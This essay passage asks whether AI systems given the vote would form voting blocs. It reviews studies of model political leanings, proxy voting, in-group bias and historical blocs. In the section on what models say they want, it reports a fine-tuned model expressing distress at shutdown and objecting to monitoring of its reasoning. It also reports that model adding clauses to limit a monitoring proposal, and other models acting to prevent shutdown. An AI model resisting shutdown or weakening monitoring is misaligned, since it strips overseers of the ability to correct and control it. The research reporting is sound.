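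Haslett and colleagues found evidence that this kind of reticence can be shallow. In all 20 attempts, five of their models refused to answer some World Values Survey questions, including whether abortion is justifiable. Three of the five (Claude Opus 4, GPT-4o and Baidu's Ernie 4.5) did answer when the instructions described them as Chinese or American nationals. They may only have been playing the part of a typical citizen. But a digital mind with the vote would be a citizen, and might answer just as easily.

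If training did leave a model with no preference, the model might vote with the human majority to avoid imposing a view of its own. Suppose ten million humans divide 52 to 48 in favour of a measure, and ten million neutral instances all vote yes because polls show that most people want it. Digital cohesion is 1 and the overlap between being digital and voting yes is about 0.56, so the instances look like a strong bloc, but the measure would have passed without them.

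The trouble comes when the polls are wrong. If they show yes ahead 51 to 49 but humans vote 51 to 49 for no, the digital voters will overturn the human result by a huge margin. Whoever published the last poll would have had more influence than anyone who campaigned on the measure.

A model with no preference might also choose at random. If ten million copies each voted by an independent coin toss, the gap between yes and no would typically be about 3,000 votes, which would rarely change a national result. But copies of one model are unlikely to be so independent, because they all read the same ballot paper. If the order of the options raised each copy's chance of voting yes from 50% to 51%, yes would lead by about 200,000 votes.

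Other models might treat "no" as the neutral choice, because it leaves things as they are. Grok and Mistral rejected most of the Swiss measures, progressive and conservative alike. A lineage with this habit would predictably vote as a bloc against reform, even if its developer had removed any left or right lean.

Abstention is the outcome best supported by current models' behavior, since many already decline to take sides. The 2025 Model Spec could also encourage abstention through its rule that the model should default to inaction when two of its highest-level principles conflict. But developers can quickly remove this habit, deliberately or by accident. A change in what a model reads can also end it, as when Gemini began voting on most of the Swiss measures once it had the full booklet. Over four generations of Qwen models, refusals fell from 9.0% to 4.6% while state-aligned answers rose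 to 33.0%. A model lineage that abstained in one election could, after an update, firmly support one side in the next.

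## Asking whose wishes the votes would follow

A digital mind might set aside its own political views, or have none, and vote as its principal would wish. It might do this out of loyalty to someone it has worked with for years, or because of its training. OpenAI, for example, wants its models to follow a chain of command. The mind might also depend on its principal, who could stop paying for the hardware it runs on. Whether such minds formed a bloc would depend on who their principals were and how much they disagreed.

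### Many principals or a few

Some writers want every citizen to have an AI delegate. Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, proposes an agent that reflects its owner's opinions and ethical intuitions and votes on every piece of legislation, though the owner can step in. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025) describes a similar proxy that would ask its owner whenever it could not work out what they wanted. Unlike these delegates, which would vote in their owners' place, a digital mind with political rights would have a vote in addition to its principal's. But if everyone has one faithful digital mind, the digital vote will divide exactly as the human vote does and change no results.

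This works only if everyone has the same number of digital minds. If a tenth of the population has ten each and everyone else has one, that tenth are the principals of just over half of all digital minds. The digital vote would still be divided, but mostly by the disagreements among people who can afford ten.

Some minds would not follow their principals. They might vote by their model's default, the position it takes when it is not acting for anyone in particular. Let f be the share of digital minds that follow their principals, h the share of principals who favour a measure, and d the share of the remaining minds that vote yes. Then

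digital yes vote = f × h + (1 − f) × d

Suppose humans favour a measure 55 to 45, each has one digital mind, and minds that don't follow their principals vote by the model's default, which is 90% in favour. If 80% of the minds follow their principals, the digital yes vote is 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 90, or 62%. If only 20% do, the yes vote is 83%. Between the first case and the second, digital cohesion rises from 0.24 to 0.66, and the overlap between being digital and voting yes rises from 0.07 to 0.30.

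Even when most digital minds vote as their principals wish, the rest can overturn the principals' majority if they lean the other way by default. Suppose 55% of principals favour a measure, 80% of digital minds follow their principals, and only 10% of the rest vote yes. The digital yes vote is then 46%. With one digital mind per human, the measure still passes with 50.5% of all votes, but with two per human it fails with 49%.

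Now suppose three firms are the principals of 50%, 30% and 20% of the minds, and each wants all its minds to vote the same way. The table shows the digital yes vote when the default is again 90% in favour.

| Firms in favour | All minds follow | 80% follow | 20% follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 18% | 72% |
| Smallest | 20% | 34% | 76% |
| Middle | 30% | 42% | 78% |
| Largest | 50% | 58% | 82% |
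| Middle and smallest | 50% | 58% | 82% |
| Largest and smallest | 70% | 74% | 86% |
| Largest and middle | 80% | 82% | 88% |
| All three | 100% | 98% | 92% |

If every mind follows its firm, the largest firm wins the digital vote when either rival agrees with it and ties when both oppose it. With one more mind, it would win even against both. The firm with 30% has no more power than the firm with 20%. If 80% of the minds follow their firms, the default decides the ties, and the digital vote matches the largest firm's position in seven of the eight rows and each smaller firm's position in five. If only 20% follow, the measure passes whatever positions the firms take.

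If the largest and smallest firms opposed the measure and every digital mind obeyed its firm, 55 to 45 support among humans would be enough to pass it only if human voters outnumbered digital voters by more than four to one.

In shareholder votes, a few asset managers already vote on behalf of millions of people who invest through mutual funds, with little idea of what those people want (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025, *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*). Some managers now let investors choose a voting policy from a short menu, but only 2% of eligible investors in Vanguard's pilot did so. A firm that rents out digital minds could likewise let each customer instruct the mind they use. If as few customers did so, the firm's default instruction would decide nearly all the votes.

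### How well a model can vote as someone else would

A mind can try to follow its principal and still get the vote wrong. Whether these mistakes produce a bloc depends more on their direction than on their number. Suppose 55% of principals favour a measure and 45% oppose it, and minds judge their principals' wishes correctly 85% of the time. If the minds are equally likely to misjudge supporters and opponents, 53.5% of them vote yes. If every mistake is a yes vote, 70% do, and if every mistake is a no vote, 40% do.

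In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) gave six models, all now old, the profiles of real people who had voted in the American presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020. On average, the models matched people's choices between the two candidates 84.5% of the time. The profiles included political views as well as demographics, which made the task fairly easy. The models did far worse in the Swiss city of Aarau, where residents had chosen among many local projects competing for a budget. The average match there was 28% for a trial ballot and under 6% for the real one.

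Many of the Aarau mistakes cancelled out. Under two proportional counting rules, the winning projects matched the human result about 70% of the time, although these rules tend to select the same cheap projects whoever votes. But some of the models' mistakes followed a pattern. Llama3-8B, the smallest open model, kept choosing from a narrow set of projects, as you would expect if it had a default of its own.

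Newer models have not done much better at the presidential task. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, also got about 85% from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small Llama model. But the predicted vote shares of some demographic groups were off by 10 percentage points or more, because mistakes about members of the same group tended to go in the same direction. Removing education from the profiles cut Claude's largest error for any education group by 64%, which suggests that it was relying on a stereotype. Removing race increased the average error for racial groups by over 40%. Taking the majority answer from several runs did not help, because it cannot correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

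*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* takes on the harder task of predicting what people think of particular policies. It uses 8,719 choices that 267 Brazilians made between pairs of proposals from the 2022 programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro. Gudiño-Rosero, who wrote the thesis, further trained six models on half of the participants and had them predict the other half's choices from a short profile of each person. The best model was right 76.7% of the time and the next best 70.4%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. In 21 of 24 comparisons, the models beat a rule that everyone prefers the proposals of the candidate on their own side, so they picked up some of the ways people depart from a party line. They were also more accurate about liberals and graduates, so digital minds built this way would follow those people's wishes more faithfully.

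Before the extra training, the models in the thesis always chose whichever proposal came first. Digital voters like these would vote unanimously, and whoever set the order of the proposals on the ballot would decide the result. The training stopped this, but a model given only a short profile still has to give the same answer for everyone who shares that profile.

Models without such training did badly in Chile, where *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* had them choose between policies on behalf of 1,991 adults. On one set of choices, they matched the person 53% to 61% of the time. A mind that ignored its principal and picked the proposal more popular among other Chileans in the study would have done better, matching 68% of the time. One model, told only a person's number on a left–right scale, got the differences between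 left-wing and right-wing Chileans roughly backwards. Labelling the ends of the scale "extreme left" and "extreme right" corrected this, but the simulated people's views remained much too alike.

You can measure how much of a model's accuracy comes from its default by testing it without any information about the person. Peng and colleagues did this in 2025 with digital twins of Americans, as Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) describe in *Synthetic Personalities*. Twins with a full record of a person's survey answers scored 0.748 for accuracy, a model with no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. Almost nine-tenths of the twins' improvement over chance therefore came from the default. The twins' answers also varied less than the humans' on 154 of 164 outcomes.

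Better information and better models can probably reduce this pull. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 Germans from a long-running household survey. The best version's answers correlated at 0.59 with the real people's, compared with about 0.20 for Peng's twins, though the two studies used different questions, so the figures are only roughly comparable. But an instance that had handled its principal's letters and accounts for years would have far more information about them than these models had.

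A pull towards typical answers need not produce a single bloc, because the typical answer may differ between groups. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) finds that a model simulating individuals has a strong tendency to return the most probable answer every time. Suppose 70% of one group and 40% of another, equal in size, favour a measure. If each digital mind gave the most common answer in its principal's group, all those voting for the first group would vote yes and all those voting for the second would vote no. Total support would be 50%, close to the human 55%, but the gap in support between the groups would grow from 30 percentage points to 100, dividing the digital minds into two blocs.

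The pattern is similar when there are several parties to choose from. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza gave Gemini 3 Flash the positions of 6,022 Germans who had voted in the 2025 federal election on taxes, immigration and climate, and how important each issue was to them. They asked Gemini which party each person should vote for and compared its advice with a formula that finds the closest party from experts' ratings of party positions. Gemini's choice matched the formula's for just under 70% of the voters and matched their actual vote for just over a third. Matching actual votes is a harsh test, because people choose parties for many reasons besides these three issues.

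Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of the voters. The formula recommended it to 19%, and just under 15% had voted for it. Gemini recommended the left-wing party Die Linke to under 2%, compared with 5% for the formula. When Gemini's recommendation differed from the formula's, it was usually for another party on the same side of politics. Minds that followed this advice when voting would still divide between left and right, but they would give some parties far more votes than their principals would.

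The Dutch data protection authority found a stronger bias when it tested chatbots before the 2025 general election. The University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) reports that the chatbots ranked one of the same two parties first in over 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in over 80%. According to DutchNews.nl (2025), the two were the far-right PVV and the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA, which the chatbots also recommended to voters whose preferences matched other parties on the same side.

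### Serving a principal's interests

A loyal mind might vote against its principal's stated wishes for the principal's own good. Political theorists call representatives delegates if they do what their constituents want, and trustees if they use their own judgement. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared the two roles using four OpenAI and Anthropic models that have since been replaced. GPT-4o wrote biographies of a hundred imaginary Americans. As delegates, the models predicted how each person would vote on contested policies, such as a higher minimum wage. As trustees, they scored how well a yes vote and a no vote would serve the person in the short and long term, then chose the vote with the higher weighted score.

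When the weighting favoured the long term, the trustees' agreement with the model's default rose from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet and from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o. An average agreement of 83% implies a mean cohesion of at least 0.66. Most of the change came from votes cast on behalf of Republicans, which agreed with the default 19% of the time under delegates and 62% under trustees. For Democrats, agreement fell slightly, from 92% to 86%, so the gap between the parties shrank from 73 percentage points to 24.

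Digital minds devoted to very different principals could thus vote almost as a bloc. The trustees may have been right to move as they did, since they generally moved towards the experts' view on questions where experts largely agree, such as vaccination. But the voters were imaginary, so nobody could ask them whether they would have accepted the judgement made for them.

### Whether the vote is the voter's own

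If a digital mind votes as its principal wishes, the principal arguably votes twice. People have raised this objection against human voters too. In the 1760s the English jurist William Blackstone defended property qualifications by arguing that people without property were too dependent to have a will of their own. Opponents of women's suffrage said that wives would merely double their husbands' votes.

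The usual reply is that everyone's vote is shaped by somebody. Children often take on their parents' party loyalties, and a miner may vote for whatever keeps the mine open. Democracies count these votes regardless of where the opinions came from. A digital mind that votes for its employer's interests because its own existence depends on them is in much the same position as the miner.

The reply is weaker when the influence comes from training. Parents have years to influence a child, but they cannot inspect the result and correct it, and the child later meets people who disagree with them. Someone who can edit a digital mind's goals can set its vote directly. Suppose an instance opposes rent control while working for a landlord on Monday, then supports it while working for a tenant on Tuesday. If it has learned nothing new about rent control, it is hard to call either view its own. Yet to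 exclude such voters, officials would have to question them about their reasons, and few humans would want to face the same test.

Lavi avoids the objection by treating the agent as a surrogate, much like a lawyer the citizen hires. That makes sense if the agent is a tool, but it doesn't help a mind like Emma, the emulation Bradley and Saad imagine, whose claim is to a say of her own.

### What a secret ballot could protect

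Democracies protect dependent voters largely through the secret ballot. It prevents employers from finding out how workers voted and punishing them for it. It also keeps workers from selling their votes, because they cannot prove how they voted. Electoral officials could similarly keep a digital mind's ballot secret from its principal.

But the principal may be able to find out how a digital mind voted without seeing its ballot. Anyone with access to the mind's memory could read what it wrote while deciding. They could also restore a copy from the day before the election, show it the ballot paper and see how it votes. By repeating this a thousand times, they could estimate how likely the original was to have voted yes. If the principal instead retrained the mind before the election to vote as they wished, they would not need to check.

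Who can do these things depends on how the principal obtained the mind. Qi and colleagues point out that users can read and modify an open-weight Llama model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it works, but can control Claude only through its prompt. A principal who rents a closed model therefore cannot look inside it, though the developer can. Modifying activations is, for now, an imprecise way to control votes. When Qi and colleagues tried it on Llama to make its predictions fairer to different groups, this did not reduce the errors.

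The law could close some of these gaps. Officials could require a copy of each voter's weights and memory in advance, let the copy vote on government hardware, and then delete it, so that the original would have no memory of the vote to reveal. A deadline months before the election would prevent last-minute retraining, but it would not remove views that somebody had trained in earlier. A ban on rehearsing the vote would be very hard to enforce against a principal with a private computer.

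Lavi thinks the loss of secrecy matters less than it seems. Armies and banks already protect their digital systems well enough to keep using them, people care less than they once did about hiding their politics, and the need for secrecy might disappear once political power is widely distributed. But armies and banks are guarding against outsiders who break in, whereas a principal may have every right to open the files. The last reason also doesn't apply if three firms are the principals, because power is then not widely distributed.

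Secrecy could also change how united the digital vote is, because a mind that can safely disobey its principal is less likely to follow it. In the example with one mind per person, if secrecy cut the share of minds that follow their principals from 80% to 20%, the digital yes vote would rise from 62% to 83%, making digital minds as a group more of a bloc. With three firms as principals, secrecy would weaken each firm's bloc, but if all the minds shared a default, they could form a single larger bloc instead.

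## Weighing the interests that a shared legal status creates

Laws on digital minds would affect all of them, whichever company trained them and whoever they act for, so digital voters would be most likely to form a single bloc on these laws. The Laboratory for the Future of Citizenship notes that the law currently classes every AI system as an object. Digital voters would therefore have a lot of law to change, but they would vote as a bloc only if they wanted the same changes.

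### Who would gain from each law

A ban on permanent deletion that only required somebody to keep the file would help almost every digital mind that cares about its own future. Storage is cheap, and the off-switch that Alexander and Simon defend would already meet this requirement. But a stored mind cannot do anything, so an ageing model might want a right to keep running, which would take hardware away from newer ones.

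Suppose a company is replacing a model, and 400 digital voters are instances of the old model and 600 are instances of the new one. If they all vote for their own interests, all 1,000 back a law against deleting old models, so their cohesion is 1. But they vote 600 to 400 against a law that makes the company keep 40% of its machines for old models, so their cohesion on that vote is 0.2. The new instances might still support this law if they expected their own model to be replaced soon, much as young workers support state pensions.

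Members of the lineages Shulman describes accept deletion after each task. Even the storage rule would leave these lineages worse off, because their owners would have to keep every copy that had ever run for an hour.

A limit on copying would divide minds with many copies from minds with few. An emulation who is the only instance of her lineage would gain, because nobody could undercut her wages by making a million copies of a rival. The rival's lineage would lose business. If 1,000 such emulations faced one lineage with a million copies, 1,000 of the 1,001 lineages would favour the limit, but 99.9% of the votes would go against it. That assumes the copies care about their lineage. If each copy cares about itself instead, existing copies might also vote for the limit, because every new copy would compete with them for work. A rule against copying a mind without its consent would be easier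 to agree on, since minds that want copies could still have them.

A similar rule for retraining would be more divisive. Some newer models might owe their existence to retraining that an older model would have refused. The rule would also matter little to minds that want humans to correct them. Some digital minds may be content to serve, while others want to choose their own work and keep what they earn. A commenter on *Consciousness Cluster*, an online article about models that claim to be conscious, argues that a fully aligned AI would decline moral standing because it would have no interests apart from those of humans. If people gave it standing anyway, it would vote for whatever was best for humans.

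Digital minds that are willing servants would presumably work without pay, and independent minds that wanted wages could not compete with them. The independent minds might then campaign for a minimum wage, which the willing servants would oppose as an obstacle to helping people.

If lawmakers transferred ownership of a model's weights from its developer to its instances, the change would be valuable to instances of closed models but much less so to instances of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can already download and run. The new owners would also have to agree on what to do with their shared weights, and a million instances with different principals might fail to.

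Digital minds would probably find it easiest to agree on gaining standing in court, since a mind with the right to sue need not use it. But *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that others can also sue a legal person. If courts made every instance of a lineage pay for harm that one instance had caused, the careful instances might prefer to remain objects, because their owners would then pay instead.

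All digital minds need hardware, so they would have a common interest in cheap electricity and more data centres, which might put them at odds with the humans who live nearby. But they would compete with each other to use the machines. Most of the other laws follow the same pattern. Digital minds have good reason to agree on rules that let each of them refuse something, and to disagree on rules that divide up something scarce.

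### When a shared status has produced a bloc

Human groups with a shared legal disadvantage have sometimes, but not always, voted as a bloc. Black Americans are the clearest American example of a bloc. In 2020 they preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 82 percentage points, according to the Survey Center on American Life's *For Black Voters, Friends and Family May be a Critical Link* (2021). That is a cohesion of at least 0.82, which Janda would call high even for a party in a legislature. Ideology does not explain this cohesion, since Literary Hub puts the share of Black Americans who identify as Democrats at 80% to 90%, although nearly a third call themselves conservative.

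In *Behind the Mule*, the political scientist Michael Dawson tried to explain why the growth of a Black middle class had not divided Black voters by class. Most of his data came from a telephone survey of 1,150 Black adults between 1984 and 1988, according to a 1995 review of the book. His explanation is linked fate, the belief that your own interests depend on those of your group. For example, residential segregation affects schooling and property values, according to MIT OpenCourseWare slides on the book, so it can hold back a Black doctor as well as a Black cleaner. If race shapes so much of a person's life, Black voters can judge their own interests quickly and fairly reliably by asking what is good for Black people.

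Linked fate only partly explains why Black Americans who disagree with the Democrats keep supporting them. In *Steadfast Democrats* (2020), Ismail White and Chryl Laird argue that Black Americans also enforce support for the party among themselves through social approval and disapproval. *We Are One* tests this idea with face-to-face interviews from a national election survey. Black respondents were more likely to call themselves Democrats when the interviewer was also Black, especially if they were conservative.

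White's team ran a more direct test in 2012, which the Princeton Alumni Weekly describes. They gave Black students $100 to donate to groups supporting Barack Obama or Mitt Romney, and nearly all chose Obama. When the team offered students money for donating anonymously to Republican-leaning groups, donations to the Democratic side fell by nearly half, but they recovered when students learned that the campus newspaper would print their names and choices. Much of the group's unity in this experiment therefore depended on other people knowing how each student donated.

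Black voters had a reason to enforce unity. If they divided evenly between the parties, neither party would have much incentive to take up their concerns, one author told the Niskanen Center. The parties' positions also mattered. White told Princeton University Press in a 2020 interview that the decisive change came in the 1960s, when the Democratic Party backed the Civil Rights Act and the Voting Rights Act. Black politicians then ran for office almost entirely as Democrats, which tied Black voters more closely to the party.

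American women had also shared a legal disadvantage, and when they won the vote nationally in 1920, politicians worried about how they would use it. Official returns did not separate men's votes from women's, so Corder and Wolbrecht (2016), in *Counting Women's Ballots*, combined election and census records to estimate how women voted in ten states in the five presidential elections from 1920 to 1936. They found that women's turnout and choice of party varied considerably by time and place. Many politically active women had themselves rejected the idea of a female bloc, arguing that women were as diverse as men.

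Region influenced how women voted more than gratitude for the vote did. Women in the North and West tended to vote Republican, while white women in the South overwhelmingly voted Democratic, even though the Democratic leadership had never supported women's suffrage, according to the National Women's History Museum's *Women's Political Participation After 1920*. Morgan Collins's *Votes for and by women* does find a common lean in the 1920 congressional elections, but this lean falls well short of a national bloc. Republicans gained more in counties with a higher proportion of women, but not in the Black Belt, the part of the South with the largest Black population.

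Women nevertheless won some changes to their legal status. Corder and Wolbrecht note that scholars credit women's suffrage with spurring early federal laws on maternity care and women's citizenship. Digital minds might similarly gain legal protections without voting as a bloc, if politicians feared that they would.

Several differences between the two groups could explain the contrast. Black Americans faced a common threat from segregation and racial violence. They mostly lived and worshipped apart from white Americans, so the people whose opinion they cared about belonged to the same group. From the 1960s the parties took opposite sides on Black Americans' rights. Women shared homes, churches and class interests with men, and both parties sought their votes. Because all these differences were present at once, comparing the groups cannot show which difference mattered most. *Rewiring Linked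 Fate* (2021) criticises later research for neglecting the history and power relations behind linked fate, which is a further reason not to expect shared status alone to produce a bloc.

### Which conditions would hold for digital minds

Digital minds would face a common threat for as long as somebody could delete or retrain them at will. Human attitudes might add to that threat, since people tend to be less generous towards AI partners in experimental games, according to *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026). But a mind that did not object to deletion would hardly feel threatened, and a mind with a kind principal might feel fairly safe. Legal protection could also reduce the threat, though a group can stay united after winning it, as Black voters have in the decades since the Civil Rights Act.

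Whether digital minds would have separate social networks is less certain. Many would spend their days working with humans who have very different interests, which would make their position more like that of women in 1920. Others would mostly deal with other digital minds. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) cites an investigation of a hacking incident involving AI agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts models. The agents called themselves "the swarm" and pressured one another strongly to conform, even to the point of dying for the group.

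In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) tested how such loyalty develops in fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models. Chen put eight agents into two groups with meaningless names and had them share out points for ten rounds. Each agent then divided ten more points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and could keep some for itself. Chen measured favouritism as the points an agent gave the member of its own group minus the points it gave the member of the other.

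With no shared history, the group label alone typically produced about 2 points of favouritism. The ten rounds added roughly another 3.5 to 8 points on eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models. Chen then gave the agents false histories. Favouritism nearly vanished when the history showed their group treating everyone equally, and reversed when it showed their group favouring the other side. In a further experiment, members of the agents' own group mistreated them. A public reprimand from the rest of the group did more to repair the damage than an apology or compensation from the offenders.

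These agents followed what they saw their group do, much as White and Laird's theory would predict. The newest models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast showed almost no favouritism. Astra divided the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies after the real rounds, but it took sides when Chen gave it a false history of polarised groups. A digital mind that ordinarily ignored its group might still join a bloc once it had seen enough others do so.

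A voting norm is harder to enforce than a norm about sharing, because ballots are secret. White's donation experiment suggests that this anonymity would let many voters break the norm. However, one instance of a model could often guess how another had voted by considering how it would have voted itself.

The parties might not take opposite sides on digital rights. The four American states that have barred AI personhood all have Republican legislatures, but that does not mean Democrats would support AI rights. Experts disagree about these rights. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), 42% of AI practitioners strongly rejected the claim that AI models will ever need protections like human rights. Another 17% rejected it less strongly and 21% were neutral, leaving about a fifth who agreed to some extent.

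If there were few digital voters, one party might champion them and the other campaign against them. But neither party could win without some of their votes if there were a billion, so both would have to court them, as both courted women voters. A very large digital electorate would therefore be less likely to be tied to one party, though it could still unite on a referendum about its own rights.

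### What models say they want

*Consciousness Cluster* gives some idea of how current models might vote on laws about themselves. The researchers took GPT-4.1, which normally denies being conscious, and trained it on 600 short examples in which it said it was conscious and had feelings while still describing itself as an AI. They then tested it on 20 preferences that the examples did not mention.

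The model acquired several new opinions. It sometimes expressed sadness about shutdown and a desire for more independence and a lasting memory, objected to people monitoring its reasoning, and said that AI systems deserved moral consideration. It did not clearly come to want a physical body or change its view of researchers testing it with hostile prompts. When the researchers invited it to contribute to a proposal for monitoring AI reasoning, it sometimes openly added clauses to limit the monitoring. It still helped with tasks that it said conflicted with its preferences.

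A Qwen model and a DeepSeek model shifted in the same directions after similar training, but by less. Claude Opus 4.0 and 4.1, since replaced, had a similar pattern without extra training. Models from four developers therefore leaned the same way on shutdown, privacy and autonomy, the subjects on which digital minds would be most likely to form a bloc.

The agreement held among models that claimed to be conscious or were unsure. Digital voters could therefore still divide over their rights because developers take different positions on their models' standing. Suppose 60% of digital voters come from models that claim interests of their own and 40% from models that call themselves tools. If the first group all support a digital bill of rights and the second all oppose it, digital cohesion is only 0.2.

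What models say about themselves has also changed with training and with how people ask. *The state of AI consciousness research* describes an earlier finding by Ethan Perez and colleagues that models strongly endorsed the statement "I am a moral patient", meaning a being whose welfare matters morally, and that feedback training strengthened this tendency. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience* (2026), by contrast, found that the models it tested consistently denied being sentient. It also examined the models' internal activity and found no clear sign that the denials were untruthful. The paper cites work by Berg and colleagues in which GPT, Claude and Gemini models usually denied having experiences, but often reported them after a prompt directed their attention to their own processing.

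The models in *Consciousness Cluster* may have been playing a part. An instruction to act as if it were conscious generally moved the original GPT-4.1's preferences in the same directions as the training did, and much further. Its training text contains many stories about conscious machines that fear being switched off, so it would have learned what such a character is supposed to want. Also, most of the tests measured what the models said, which can differ from what they would do.

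Giving digital minds the vote might itself encourage them to act as if they were conscious. A state that registered a model as a voter would be telling it that it had political standing of its own, which is close to instructing it to act that way. Tests on models without the vote could therefore underestimate how united digital voters would be about their rights.

### Whether models favour other AI systems

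A digital mind might also vote for other digital minds because it prefers them to humans. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested for this preference by having models choose between two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a model. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and human research assistants made some of the same choices. The table gives the results for pairs in which GPT-4 wrote the model's description.

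| Item described | Humans choosing GPT-4's version | Models choosing GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% |
| Films | 58% | 70% |

Only 13 people took part, six for each kind of item, so the human figures are rough. The models are also old. When GPT-3.5 wrote the film summaries, models and humans chose them about equally often.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 21,828 choices made by AI models to see whether each model favoured its own writing over other models'. The difference was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so it could easily be zero. Models from different developers shared a preference for AI-written text, so an election leaflet written by one company's model would probably appeal to other companies' models too.

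That is weak evidence of loyalty, however, because nobody told the models who wrote each description. They may only have liked the style. A human candidate could get the same advantage by having a model write her leaflets.

Results differ in experiments that tell models who they are dealing with. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) divided 64 agents into two groups and had them choose among 13 ways of splitting points between two recipients. Agents favoured their own group when the other group also consisted of agents, but not when the researchers said it was entirely human.

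Soffer and colleagues measured trust instead. They asked twelve open-weight models questions with one right answer and showed them the answers of seven other participants, who all gave the same wrong answer. The table shows how often the models switched to the wrong answer for each label the researchers gave the other participants.

| Who gave the wrong answer | Share of answers that followed it |
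|---|---|
| Participants with no label | 13.3% |
| AI assistants | 17.4% |
| Humans | 11.8% |
| Models of the same family | 16.4% |
| GPT models (a different family) | 6.9% |
| Members of the same colour group | 16.4% |
| Members of the other colour group | 4.2% |

The models followed other AI systems somewhat more than they followed unlabelled participants, but they did not significantly discount humans. They discounted a rival model family much more, and a group whose only distinguishing feature was the word "green" more still. If models were naturally loyal to AI systems, you would expect the distinction between AI and human to matter most. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, they followed the unlabelled majority only 6.7% of the time, and most of the group effects disappeared. Leading models now usually reason this way, so the effects may be weak in them.

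Other experiments have found models acting to prevent the shutdown of other models, which looks more like solidarity than a taste in prose does.

All this behaviour could be imitation. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models, which had only learned to predict text, favoured the in-group and disparaged the out-group. They presumably learned this from human writing. Later training can change these biases, and Soffer and colleagues suggest that developers may keep models from distrusting humans by rewarding deference to people.

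Digital minds might vote together because they share an interest or because they imitate the group loyalty they have read about. The votes would count the same, but a bloc based on imitation would be much less predictable. A shared interest in avoiding deletion would last as long as the threat did, whereas imitated loyalty would depend on what digital minds had read and how campaigners described the election. For example, if a party presented a vote on data centres as humans against machines, digital voters might unite because threatened groups do so in the texts they learned from, but their developers could train this habit out of them before the next election.

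## Working out whether the divisions stack or cross

The same digital voters could split over a new tax and unite behind a law protecting digital minds from deletion, even on a single ballot. Suppose 600 humans and 400 digital voters vote on both measures. Of the digital voters, 250 are instances of a model from developer X and 150 are instances of a model from developer Y. The votes in this example are invented, but they are based on what seems plausible from the evidence so far, which is that models from different developers lean different ways on an ordinary policy and nearly agree about survival.

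| | Tax (yes–no) | Deletion law (yes–no) |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 300–300 | 240–360 |
| Developer X's instances | 200–50 | 240–10 |
| Developer Y's instances | 30–120 | 140–10 |
| All digital voters | 230–170 | 380–20 |
| Whole electorate | 530–470 | 620–380 |
| Digital cohesion | 0.15 | 0.9 |
| Overlap of human–digital line with vote | 0.07 | 0.56 |
| Overlap of developer with vote, digital voters only | 0.59 | 0.06 |

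Knowing a digital voter's developer tells you a lot about how they will vote on the tax, but knowing only that they are digital tells you almost nothing. The reverse is true for the deletion law. The human–digital division therefore cuts across the division over the tax and stacks with the one over deletion.

Which of these patterns shapes politics depends on what the parties compete over. If one party forms to support the tax and another to oppose it, humans make up 57% of the first party's voters and 64% of the second's, so both parties have to appeal to humans and digital minds. If the parties form around the deletion law instead, humans make up 39% of one party's voters and 95% of the other's. An election would then look like a contest between humans and machines, even though two-fifths of the humans would support the mostly digital party.

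### How crossing ties moderate conflict

In a 1959 article, the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset argued that a democracy's stability depends heavily on whether it settles its big conflicts one at a time. Western countries had fought over the place of the church, over workers' right to vote and bargain collectively, and over the distribution of income. Where several of these conflicts were unresolved at once, the same people opposed each other in all of them, and each side came to see the other's victory as a moral threat.

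Austria was Lipset's clearest example. Catholics and Social Democrats there disagreed about all three issues, and each camp ran so many clubs and associations that its members had little social contact with the other. He contrasted them with voters who have ties to both sides. A working-class Catholic in 1950s West Germany probably voted for the Christian Democrats, but was much more tolerant of the Social Democrats than the average middle-class Catholic. Lipset thought that people with such divided ties have an interest in keeping political conflict mild. He also pointed out that miners, sailors and lumbermen, whose jobs keep them mostly among fellow workers, tend to vote overwhelmingly for the far left. Digital minds that deal mostly with other digital minds would be similarly isolated.

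His comparison of German regions is most relevant to a group that has only just won political rights. Prussia denied workers an equal vote until 1918, and revolutionary Marxism persisted there. In southern Germany, where workers gained full citizenship in the late nineteenth century, socialists settled for gradual reform. If digital minds had to fight for a generation to be safe from deletion, a lasting split over taxes and property might likewise form between them and humans.

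Lipset's evidence on crossing ties is mostly national histories and a few findings about individual voters. He acknowledged that his examples do not explain why some countries handled their conflicts better than others. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since a calm country can more easily settle one issue before the next comes up. In *Cross-cutting Cleavages and Ethnic Conflict*, Robertson and Pop-Eleches (2011) ran survey experiments in Kyrgyzstan and argue that crossing divisions alone are not enough to make ethnic groups cooperate, because much depends on how the divisions are structured.

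Lipset's account of human voters may not apply to digital minds. His German Catholic belonged to a union and a parish and had years of friendships in both. An instance that X trained and a landlord employs also has ties that could pull its vote in different directions, but it may not feel torn between them. It might vote according to whichever tie the campaign brought to mind.

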